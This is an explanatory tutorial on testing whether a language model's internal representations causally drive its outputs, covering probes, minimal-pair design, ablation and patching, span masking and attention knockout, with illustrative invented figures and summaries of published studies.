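# Testing whether an internal representation drives a language model's output: minimal pairs, span masking and control clauses

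## What it means for a model to use a representation

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, have become good at finding representations, which are patterns in the activations that carry information about something a person would recognise, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a statement. Finding a representation shows that the information is present. It is harder to show that the model's answer depends on it, because a network can compute something without using it.

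### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel called the residual stream. Every token position has its own stretch of this channel, and each layer adds to what it finds there:

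h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to each of the other positions (in chat models, only the earlier ones) and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

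Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes tends to stay there unless a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything downstream reads it.

Researchers usually look for a representation with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers collect texts labelled for the property, run them through the model, and record the activations at some layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from those activations and test it on texts it has not seen. The simplest probe is linear. It takes the dot product of the activation vector h and a fixed direction w, giving a single number, r = w·h, that is higher when the property is present.

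### Anna and the almond cake

Replacing "allergic" with "partial" in the prompt "Anna, who is allergic to nuts, was offered the almond cake. Did she take it?" gives a second prompt that differs only in the property under test. The two prompts form a minimal pair. "Who is allergic to nuts" is the critical clause, and its tokens are the critical span.

We can score the output for this pair as y = logit(no) − logit(yes). The score is positive when the model leans towards "no", and it registers shifts too small to change the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use a score of the same form, logit(True) minus logit(False), and count an answer as flipped when the sign changes. Suppose we measure the representation with a linear probe for "cannot eat nuts" at the last token of the prompt, and call the probe's output r. With invented numbers, the "allergic"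 prompt might give r = 2.4 and y = 3.0, and the "partial" prompt r = −1.6 and y = −2.0.

Three claims about these invented figures are easy to confuse. The first is that the text affects the output, because swapping one word changes y by 5.0. The second is that the representation tracks the text, because the same swap changes r by 4.0. The third is that the representation drives the output, meaning that the model answers "no" because its activations carry "cannot eat nuts". The figures support the first two claims but do not yet test the third, which is usually the one people care about.

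It is tempting to infer it anyway. Over a hundred such pairs r and y would rise and fall together, perhaps almost perfectly. But the same correlation would appear under either of two arrangements:

Chain: "allergic" clause → "cannot eat nuts" → "no"

Fork: "cannot eat nuts" ← "allergic" clause → "no"

In the fork, the clause is a common cause of the representation and the answer, affecting each by a separate route. Perhaps some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) respond to the bare word "allergic" near an offer of food and directly raise the probability of "no", because stories that contain both tend to end in a refusal. Meanwhile, another part of the network computes that Anna cannot eat nuts and writes this into the residual stream, where no later component uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability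 Claims to Generalise*, describe the same problem for models that decline harmful requests. They note that activations at one layer may predict refusal accurately only because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both.

Mixtures of chain and fork are possible, and probably common. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease, but it also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin acts on the disease too. Comparing treated with untreated patients measures the drug's direct effect and its effect through aspirin together, so separating them requires controlling whether patients take aspirin.

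### Present but unused

Probes can find information that a model doesn't need, so the difference between containing information and using it matters in practice. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on tasks that either did or did not require a given linguistic property, and found that probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

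*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where a model had answered incorrectly, a linear probe on the final layer could often identify the correct answer. In one condition, its accuracy on these trials was 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. This is good evidence that information can be available in a model's activations without determining its output, though the result doesn't show why the model failed to use it.

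As Millière points out, a probe's accuracy may also reflect the probe rather than the model, because a sufficiently powerful classifier can learn the property for itself from other cues in the activations or memorise its training examples. One way to check for this is to train the same classifier on shuffled labels. If its accuracy is much lower on those, the original probe is more likely to have found something in the model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

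### Changing the representation alone

"Cause" has a fairly narrow experimental meaning in this field. A representation causes an output if the output changes when an experimenter changes the representation, keeps the text the same, and lets the rest of the computation run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an effect depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. The paper defines a mediator as a part of the network that carries an influence from input to output. A mediator's indirect effect is the change in the output score when the experimenter sets the mediator to a value it would not have taken by itself.

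In Anna's example, we run the "allergic" prompt while forcing r down to its value in the "partial" prompt. The last two rows below show alternative outcomes, and all the numbers are again invented.

| Run | r | y |
|---|---|---|
| "allergic" prompt, untouched | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| "partial" prompt, untouched | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "allergic" prompt, r forced to −1.6: chain | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| "allergic" prompt, r forced to −1.6: fork | −1.6 | 2.9 |

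Both outcomes are consistent with all the results from the untouched runs. A value in between, such as y = 1.0, would suggest that part of the clause's influence passes through the representation and part bypasses it.

Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. A researcher can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, but Vig and colleagues note that one can run a network on the same input again under any intervention. The difficulty is changing one concept alone. If a direction in the activations carries several concepts, an edit meant for "cannot eat nuts" also changes others, such as how unpleasant the sentence sounds, and any change in the answer may be due to those.

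It is therefore worth testing the output and the internal concept separately. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. In one test, they changed a feature of the picture to see whether the predicted label changed as it should. In another, they removed the internal concept to see whether performance dropped to chance on the labels that need it but held up on the others. The models did well on the first test and failed the second, but the failure may be partly due to the removal method, which took out only a single linear direction. They also note that a model's behaviour might follow the input properly while its internal concept does not.

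### Necessary, sufficient, or both

An intervention can test whether a representation is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the representation is removed, or sufficient, meaning that supplying the representation makes the behaviour appear. Barez and colleagues pair necessity with ablation, which removes the component, and sufficiency with patching, which copies the component's activation from a run that has the relevant information into a run that lacks it. In the example, one removes "cannot eat nuts" from the "allergic" run and checks whether the "no" weakens, or copies it into the "partial" run and checks whether a "no" appears.

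The tests for sufficiency and necessity can disagree. Suppose the model holds "cannot eat nuts" in two places and either is enough to produce "no". Copying one of them into the "partial" run produces "no", so it is sufficient. Deleting the same one from the "allergic" run changes nothing, because the other remains, so it is not necessary. A representation can also be necessary without being sufficient. To answer correctly, the model must represent both that Anna cannot eat nuts and that an almond cake contains them. Deleting the allergy removes the "no", but copying the allergy into a prompt about a plain sponge cake doesn't produce "no", because the model doesn't represent that cake as containing nuts.

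Joshi and colleagues argue that a common error in the field is to treat evidence of sufficiency as evidence of necessity. Researchers often report a successful patch as the discovery of *the* mechanism, when other pathways might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues classify claims using Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Strict necessity is a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what would have happened to one given answer. They judged that about half of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute it more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

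Necessity is hard to test because an ablation that leaves the answer unchanged may have been incomplete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity, since the information may survive in neighbouring directions, where a newly trained probe can still find it and the model presumably can too. When the experimenters erased the whole subspace, no linear probe they fitted could recover the information, and the representations turned out to matter for behaviour.

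### Early experiments, 2020–2021

Researchers had edited activations before 2020, but Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular and systematic. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of he to she of about 0.14. Given "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect of changing the noun, measured as the proportional increase in this ratio, was about 92.6. They then split such effects into direct and indirect effects. To measure the direct effect, they changed the noun but held one component at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but gave the component the value it would have had under "man". On a related set of sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest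 standard GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. This result locates an influence fairly precisely, but doesn't by itself identify what information those heads carry.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, uses a property by deleting information about it and measuring the effect on word prediction. The method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the direction the probe found, and repeats with new probes until none does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.00% before, 94.21% after). Deleting coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.65%,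 so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information rather than from the number of directions removed.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for the task, though six data points are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation. The phrase result also needs care because BERT could see the word it was predicting, which makes the task close to copying. With the word hidden, deleting the same property lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.46%. The method also leaves in place any information that a linear probe can't read, and it removes anything that correlates with the information it targets.

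Deleting a representation can show that it mattered, but not that the model used it in the expected way. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered a representation instead, using a technique called AlterRep. They tested BERT on sentences such as "The skater the officers love [blank] happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and should agree with "skater". They edited BERT's activations at the blank to encode that the verb was inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, this edit should make it give more probability to "are", which agrees with "officers".

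Pushing the representation in one direction raised BERT's error by up to 14 percentage points in layer 7 of 12. Pushing it the other way reduced error by at most 2 points, since the initial error of 8% left little room for improvement. On sentences BERT initially got wrong, the improvement reached 16 points. Sentences whose two nouns were both singular or both plural showed no significant change, and edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. This result goes further than another ablation because the rules of grammar determined the direction of the change in advance.

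Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues were more confident about the layers where edits had an effect than about those where they didn't, because the edits were linear and BERT is not. A layer where an edit seems to have no effect may still use the same information in a form the edit didn't change.

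## Writing the minimal pairs

The experimenter has to settle the wording of the prompts before working with the model, because the wording limits what any later measurement can show, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' test of verb agreement.

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, credits Marvin and Linzen with introducing them to systematic tests of language models in 2018. Each pair contained a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and the test was whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The BLiMP benchmark later extended this to 67,000 pairs. Experiments on activations need a slightly different kind of pair, in which both texts are acceptable but require different next words.

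### A template with slots

The property has to be narrow enough, like "cannot eat nuts", for a small change of wording to change whether it holds. "Has views about food" is too broad because too many different changes would count. The experimenter then writes a template, a sentence frame with one slot for the critical clause and other slots for the surrounding material.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built pairs for 29 grammatical tasks in this way. They started from SyntaxGym, a collection of test suites that each examine one feature of English. Its suite on subject–verb agreement groups sentences in fours:

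- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator are good.

Dropping the ungrammatical sentences leaves two, but they differ in two respects. SyntaxGym gives the second noun the opposite number from the subject, so a pair made from these sentences would change "author" to "authors" and "senators" to "senator" at once. Arora and colleagues therefore held the second noun fixed and turned the verb into the answer:

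- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

Every item in a suite has its parts in the same order, so the parts can serve as slots. To make a new pair, a program draws a singular subject for one sentence and a plural subject for the other, with matching verbs. It then draws one preposition and one second noun to use in both sentences. This way, a suite of fewer than 50 items yields many pairs. Arora and colleagues removed by hand the options that produced doubtful English in some combinations.

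They drew 200 training pairs for each task and added each pair again in reverse, so that every sentence served as both donor and recipient and the two answers were exactly balanced.

### Lining up the tokens

Patching requires each position in one run to have a counterpart in the other. If the tokeniser keeps "allergic" whole but splits its replacement in two, every later word shifts one position later, and copying activations position by position puts the activation for "nuts" at the position of "to".

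Experimenters differ in how strictly they match token counts. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which compares real drug names with altered versions, kept a set of prompts only if the names all had the same number of tokens and the full prompts did too. Some of CausalGym's tasks can't meet that standard because one sentence has words that the other lacks ("The infant who was brought the sandwich" against "The infant brought the sandwich"). Arora and colleagues align such pairs at the last token of each part of the template. This makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, since the last token of a phrase is the only one in it whose representation can reflect the whole phrase.

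*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs prompts more loosely. It compares a request with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusal), which can have a very different length. The method repeats activations from the shorter prompt until the lengths match. The paper calls this "arbitrary" but reports that it works well in practice. Even if it does, a result at a single token is hard to interpret, because that token has no real counterpart in the other prompt.

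In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, the tokens before the first change have identical activations in both runs, so a probe that reads only those positions gives the same output for both prompts. An experimenter can use this by placing the critical clause late in the prompt.

### One token for each answer

The output score for Anna, logit(no) − logit(yes), requires each answer to begin with one known token. Tokenisers often have separate tokens for "no", "No" and "no" with a space in front, and a model may split probability among them. Katz recommends keeping the format consistent and matching the leading space the model would produce.

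Checking which tokens the model emits is safer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five speech models to name a speaker's emotion by answering A, B, C or D. One model, Audio-Flamingo-3, always used tokens that merge the letter with a parenthesis, so scoring the bare letters would have measured tokens it never produced. Peng and Nuchged also rotated the four emotions through the four letters, so that a bias toward the letter A would not be mistaken for a judgement about anger.

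Some answers don't fit in one token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies models that read numbers off bar charts, and it scores the whole number by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

S(a) = Σ log P(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The output score is then S(a) − S(a′), where a is the correct answer to one member of the pair and a′ is the correct answer to the other. Alternatively, the prompt can restrict the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and lists the same permitted answers in both prompts.

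### Checking the unmodified model

Before any intervention, the experimenter runs both prompts to check that the model answers them differently, because otherwise there is no behaviour to explain. Arora and colleagues tested Pythia models, which differ in size but are trained on the same data. On tasks where guessing gives 50%, average accuracy was 62% for the smallest model they tested, with 14 million parameters, and 89% for the largest, with 6.9 billion.

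The smallest model had 38% accuracy on a task where the correct continuation of "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" was "ever", and the correct continuation of the same sentence beginning with "The" was "never". Swapping its entire activation between the two prompts barely changed the answer (a log odds-ratio of 0.10, where 0 means no effect), yet a direction trained to produce the other answer scored 5.50. Without the baseline check, a researcher might have reported that direction as the model's mechanism for handling "ever".

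*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an is/are pair only if the unmodified model passes a check on its answers to both sentences. This filter is reasonable when the question is how a model produces agreement, but the results then don't apply to sentences the model gets wrong.

Filtering on the size of the effect is riskier. *What's in a Name?* also required the real drug name to score more than 0.1 above the fully altered one, and 168 sets remained after all the filters. The average effect in those sets will be larger than the average over all the sets the experimenters wrote. Requiring a matching partner can also exclude items. Peng and Nuchged needed pairs of recordings with the same speaker and the same words, which existed for 866 of 1,014 test clips in one collection but only 474 of 1,000 in the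 other. The simplest remedy is to report how many pairs remain after each stage.

### Keeping templates and words for the final test

A probe should be tested on pairs it wasn't trained on. Arora and colleagues ensured that no test sentence had appeared in training, but their program uses the same fillers in both sets, so individual words in the test sentences may well have appeared in training. A stricter split reserves whole templates and a separate vocabulary for testing. The equivalent in speech is to reserve speakers, as Peng and Nuchged did.

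Such splits can fail without anyone noticing. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, meant to keep all questions that share source documents on the same side of each split. An early version of their code mistakenly took the group label from the part of each question's identifier that encoded the number of reasoning steps. This produced 120 groups instead of 18,534 and no longer separated the questions by document. After the fix, the score of a classifier that used only surface features of the text fell from 0.608 to 0.568, where 0.5 is chance.

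### Ruling out the word itself

Replacing "allergic" with "partial" changes the meaning of Anna's clause, but it also removes the word itself. A representation that separates the two prompts might track either the meaning or the word. The same problem affects research on emotion, where the texts often contain emotion words such as "furious".

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) has 192 short stories covering eight emotions. Each conveys its emotion through the situation, without naming it or using a close synonym, and is paired with a neutral version. In one story about rage, a man finds that his brother has secretly emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother only co-signed the account. Both versions have the same characters, papers on display and telephone, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

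This rules out emotion words as the explanation, but not vocabulary in general. A tool that scores sentiment by looking up individual words still separated the emotional stories from the neutral ones, because the emotional ones contain words such as "death" and "died". The emotional stories may also be more vivid. To test for that, Keeman added 48 vivid passages with no human stakes, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass. If a probe also responds to these passages, it is probably detecting descriptive detail. The two stories in each pair differ almost throughout, so few of their tokens can be aligned.

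Minimal pairs made from recorded speech can keep the words exactly the same. Peng and Nuchged paired clips in which one actor says the same sentence with two different emotions, so neither the transcript nor the speaker can explain a difference between the clips. Angry speech tends to be louder, however, so loudness could explain one. When they equalised the volume of every clip, the accuracy of their emotion decoder changed by at most 0.022, so loudness is an unlikely explanation for its success.

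### Swapping roles

Another solution is to use the same words in both prompts but swap their roles. Anna could be "allergic to nuts and partial to shellfish" in one prompt and "partial to nuts and allergic to shellfish" in the other. A component that responds just to the word "allergic" near an offer of cake would respond in both, so it can't explain why only one prompt leads to "no".

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) arrived at this design after simpler ones had failed. The prompts describe a small map of labelled points, and the model must choose between two opening moves, A and B. Sion wanted to know whether the activations just before the answer carry information about the path the model does not take. The original target was the end point of that path, but in all 300 pilot maps this point had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it without following any path.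 Sion then chose a point partway along the path, but only two points could occupy that position, one on the chosen path and one on the other. A decoder could therefore identify the chosen point and select the other by elimination. This indirect method got both members of a pair right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a decoder that targeted the unchosen point directly.

In the final version, the unchosen path forks. One branch leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second prompt swaps them. The best opening move, the labels and the number of times each label occurs are the same in both prompts. A decoder that receives only the model's choice and a fixed representation of each label must therefore give the same answer for both prompts. The correct answers differ, so it is right at most once per pair and its accuracy cannot exceed 0.5.

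Sion also put the changed lines after the labels that the decoder uses, and confirmed that the activations at those labels were bit-for-bit identical. The decoder's accuracy on the unchosen path was then 0.521, which is not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18). The same kind of decoder picked out a point on the chosen path from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy, so it was not simply too weak to read the activations. When the changed lines came before the labels, whose activations could then differ, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 0.703. The model may still represent the unchosen path in some form the decoder misses, but the 68.8% from the earlier design was not good evidence that it does.

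### A near-perfect score from editing alone

Han and colleagues show most clearly that how the pairs are made can produce the result. They examined tests of whether a set of passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. An invented example is the question "Where was the director of *The Glass Harbour* born?" One passage names the director as Mara Lindt, and another says that Mara Lindt was born in Graz. The test's builder breaks the link between the passages by changing the name in the birthplace passage to Tom Reyes. A good scorer should then score the original set higher than the broken one.

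Eleven systems scored between 0.732 and 0.998 on 2,214 pairs of this kind. The score is the share of pairs in which a system ranks the original higher, counting ties as half. Han and colleagues then tried a scorer that uses only the probability a language model assigns to each passage separately, so it cannot follow a chain from one passage to another. It scored 0.997, because a name that doesn't belong makes a passage slightly less probable, which is enough to rank the original higher.

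They therefore wrote a third version in which Tom Reyes replaces Mara Lindt in both passages. This version also carries traces of editing, but its chain is intact. On a slightly larger sample of 2,276 pairs, a simple probe with a score of 0.995 on the ordinary test scored 0.932 when ranking the untouched set above the consistent version, although neither has a broken chain. It scored only 0.692 when ranking the consistent version above the broken one. Much of its near-perfect result on the ordinary test seems to have come from detecting edits.

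This comparison is still uneven, because the consistent version has two edited passages and the broken version has one. On 122 pairs from another dataset, the same probe first scored 0.205 below chance, so it seemed to rank broken chains above consistent ones. When Han and colleagues edited a second passage in the broken version, the probe scored 0.180 above chance. They caution that the extra edit may have changed how natural the passage sounded as well as the number of edits. Three other language models rated the edited passages as clearly less natural than the originals.

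Equalising the amount of editing is difficult when the change is large. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes attempts to match rewrites of medical case descriptions with harmless paraphrases of the same size. The match was exact for a one-word change. But one colourful rewrite of a description 58 word pieces long involved 222 token edits, and the best paraphrase after 50 retries involved only 142. This is a practical reason to keep the critical clause short.

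Han and colleagues' best remedy resembles the role swap. They use two replacement names, say Reyes and Okafor, and build four sets: Reyes in both passages, Okafor in both, and the two mixed combinations. Each edited passage appears once in an intact chain and once in a broken one, so a scorer that adds up separate judgements of the passages scores exactly at chance. All eleven systems did better than chance, with averages between 0.808 and 0.984, so they do respond to whether the names agree. This doesn't settle whether they reason from one passage to the next, because a program that only checks whether the two names match also gets a perfect score.

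### Differences within pairs

Prompts vary widely for reasons unrelated to the property. Some foods are more tempting than others, and some phrasings favour "yes". Suppose we weaken Anna's clause so that one prompt in each pair says she dislikes nuts and the other says she likes them, and we measure the output score y for five dishes. The numbers are invented.

| Dish | y, "dislikes" | y, "likes" | Difference |
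|---|---|---|---|
| Almond cake | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Walnut bread | −1.8 | −2.9 | 1.1 |
| Peanut soup | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pecan pie | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Hazelnut spread | −3.2 | −4.4 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If we treat the columns as two unrelated groups, the difference between their means is 1.0 with a standard error of about 2.6, and the clause appears to do nothing detectable. The differences within pairs also average 1.0, but their standard error is about 0.07. The effect is small and very steady. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference:

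Var(y − y′) = Var(y) + Var(y′) − 2 Cov(y, y′)

A dish that raises one score raises the other by nearly the same amount, so the covariance is large and cancels most of the variation. The same thing happens with real texts. Keeman ran an emotion classifier on the stories and compared the emotional and neutral ones using both an unpaired and a paired test. The unpaired test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, and the paired test gave about 10⁻²⁴.

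Subtraction removes only what the two prompts share. If "dislikes" also makes the sentence sound more negative, that difference stays in every row, and adding more pairs will only measure the combined effect more precisely. Pairs from the same template are also not independent, which affects the confidence intervals.

Pairing also changes the chance level. Sion at first counted a success only when a decoder got both prompts in a pair right, and took chance to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That assumes the two guesses are independent. A decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two prompts, but guesses which answer goes with which prompt, gets both right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half. In a simulation of such decoders, every run passed the 0.25 threshold. Sion switched to scoring each prompt separately against 0.5, while still grouping related prompts in the significance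 test.

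## Masking a span of the input

Changing a word in the critical clause shows how the output depends on the wording. To find out whether the model uses the clause at all, an experimenter can mask it. There are four common ways to do this. Counting one token per word, they turn Anna's prompt into the following:

| Method | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "Anna was offered the almond cake." |
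| Filler | "Anna, who is new in town, was offered the almond cake." |
| Embedding replacement | "Anna, [five neutral vectors], was offered the almond cake." |
| Attention knockout | The original sentence, but some or all later tokens cannot attend to the clause |

Each method has side effects that can make the results misleading. Both r and y may hardly change even though the model needed the clause, or change a lot even though it did not.

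### Deleting the text

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* defines the effect of a deletion as the distance between two outputs:

effect = d(M(x), M(x without S))

Here M is the model, S is the deleted span and d is any measure of how much the outputs differ. In the paper's example, the experimenter deletes "Hint: B" from a question about the first US president to see whether the hint influenced the answer.

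Deleting the clause removes it completely, but also shortens the prompt, so the two runs no longer line up for patching, and the remaining text may be ungrammatical. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion because deletion changes token positions and requires retokenising the text, which may split the neighbouring words differently.

The change of position matters if the model finds things by their order. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a lookup task and found that it relied almost entirely on the items' places in the sequence. It was perfect on lists of up to eight objects but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. Suppose a prompt states that Mary likes bananas and John likes oranges, then that Mary lives in Paris and John in Mumbai, and asks where the person who likes oranges lives. A model that worked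 purely by order would match the second fruit to the second city and answer "Mumbai". If we delete the statement about bananas, which the question doesn't depend on, oranges become the first fruit and the model answers "Paris".

The opposite error is possible too, because a model can often work out what is missing. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then overwrote some of the numbers and asked for the next one. Accuracy was still 50% with 40% of the numbers corrupted. They found similar recoveries in five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, although accuracy fell steadily as they corrupted more of the text. A correct answer after a deletion therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted words when they were present. It may have used them in the intact prompt and inferred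 them from context in the damaged one.

### Overwriting it with filler

Filler can keep the sentence grammatical, and if it has as many tokens as the clause, it also keeps every later token in place. But filler has content of its own, so the choice of filler can determine the result. For example, a newcomer might be more likely to accept cake out of politeness, and y would then reflect the difference between having an allergy and being new in town. Garg and Beck replaced words with function words, which have little content. In their experiments, this and deletion reduced accuracy the most, while shuffling the letters inside words reduced it less.

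### Overwriting the embeddings

An experimenter can replace the clause's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. This keeps the prompt the same length and doesn't require writing another clause, but the experimenter still has to choose the new vectors.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks a word by replacing its embedding with that of a dedicated [MASK] token, and argues that this removes the word's meaning without introducing artefacts. It rejects zeros and averages because they may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and so act as a signal themselves. Using a mask token seems reasonable for a model like BERT, which was trained on text containing mask tokens. Most chat models were not, so a mask token may be as unfamiliar an input for them as a vector of zeros.

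Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, measured how much this choice can matter in a chess model that takes four silent reasoning steps before it writes a move. At each step, the model receives its last hidden vector as input in place of a word embedding. These four input positions hold no text, but an experimenter can mask them in the same ways. The table gives results on 1,000 chess positions. An answer is well-formed if a program could parse it as a move.

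| Content of the four positions | Legal moves | Well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 56.7% | 100% |
| One fixed average vector | 56.5% | 100% |
| Random vectors of matching size | 55.5% | 100% |
| Positions removed | 54.7% | 100% |
| Padding embeddings | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zeros | 11.3% | 19.0% |

The second and third rows suggest that the model hardly uses the content of these positions, because replacing it with something uninformative made no detectable difference. An experimenter who had only replaced it with zeros would have concluded that the model depends heavily on it.

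Filling the positions with the embedding of the padding token did more harm than removing them. Kshirsagar had intended padding as a gentler control, since it keeps the sequence at its original length. On 113 boards the move was legal with the positions removed but not with padding, and on 27 boards the reverse was true. Kshirsagar's explanation is that the model had always ignored padding in training and now had to attend to it.

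The last column supports this. About 55% of the well-formed answers were legal moves with the padding mask and 59% with the zero mask, close to the 57% for the untouched model. Nearly all the damage therefore seems to have been to the form of the answer rather than the choice of move.

Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same pattern. Kshirsagar compares these results with those of Switch, a model that reasons silently about mathematics. Zeros were again the most harmful, followed by skipping the step and then by random vectors. The Switch paper concludes that the silent steps contribute to the model's answers. The evidence for this is somewhat stronger than in the chess case because random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, but the collapse under zeros adds little support.

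### Blocking attention to it

Attention knockout leaves the text alone and cuts the connections that lead out of it. For a receiving position i and a position j that it could read, an attention head computes a score s(i, j). The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + m(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) + m(i, k))

The mask term m is normally 0 for the positions that i may read. To block the clause, the experimenter sets m(i, j) = −∞ for every j in the critical span. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the attention weights from i to the span become exactly zero. The tokens and their positions do not change. The model still computes the clause's activations, but position i gets nothing from them in the blocked layers.

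The other weights must still add up to 1, so they grow. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the last position attends to four tokens. The last column shows how much each token would push the model towards "no" if it had all of the head's attention.

| Token | exp(score) | Weight before | Weight after | Push towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| allergic | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
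| cake | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| ? | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Before the knockout the scores sum to 10 after exponentiation, and afterwards to 5, so each remaining weight doubles. The head's total push towards "no" was 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3, and it is now 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. It has fallen by 1.7, although "allergic" was contributing 2.0, because "cake" now counts for twice as much. In general:

fall = (attention on the span) × (average push of the span − average push of the rest)

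where both averages use the original attention weights. A knockout therefore measures how the span differs from whatever else the head was reading. If the other tokens had also pushed towards "no" by 4 on average, blocking "allergic" would have changed nothing, even though it had half of the head's attention. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive an equivalent formula for models that describe images. They use it to estimate the effect of blocking each head's view of the picture, since running a separate knockout for every head and every word would take too long.

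An experimenter can also drop the blocked weights without rescaling the others, but then the head's weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in normal use. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the two options and finds that rescaling can make the disturbance smaller or larger. In the example, the disturbance is 1.7 with rescaling and 2.0 without. Rescaling would have made it larger if the other tokens had pushed towards "yes".

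Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found that GPT-2 depends unusually strongly on the first position in the prompt. They connect this with attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention without being relevant. Blocking a sink forces the attention head to put that weight on other tokens, so a clause at the very start of a prompt is a poor candidate for knockout.

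### Leakage through later tokens

If a knockout only stops the last token, where the answer appears, from attending to a clause, the clause can look irrelevant even when it is essential. This is because its information can leak through other tokens. For example, the words "was offered the almond cake" come after the clause about Anna's allergy, so they can attend to it. By the middle layers, the activations at "cake" may already carry the information that Anna can't eat it, and the last token can get this from "cake" without attending to "allergic".

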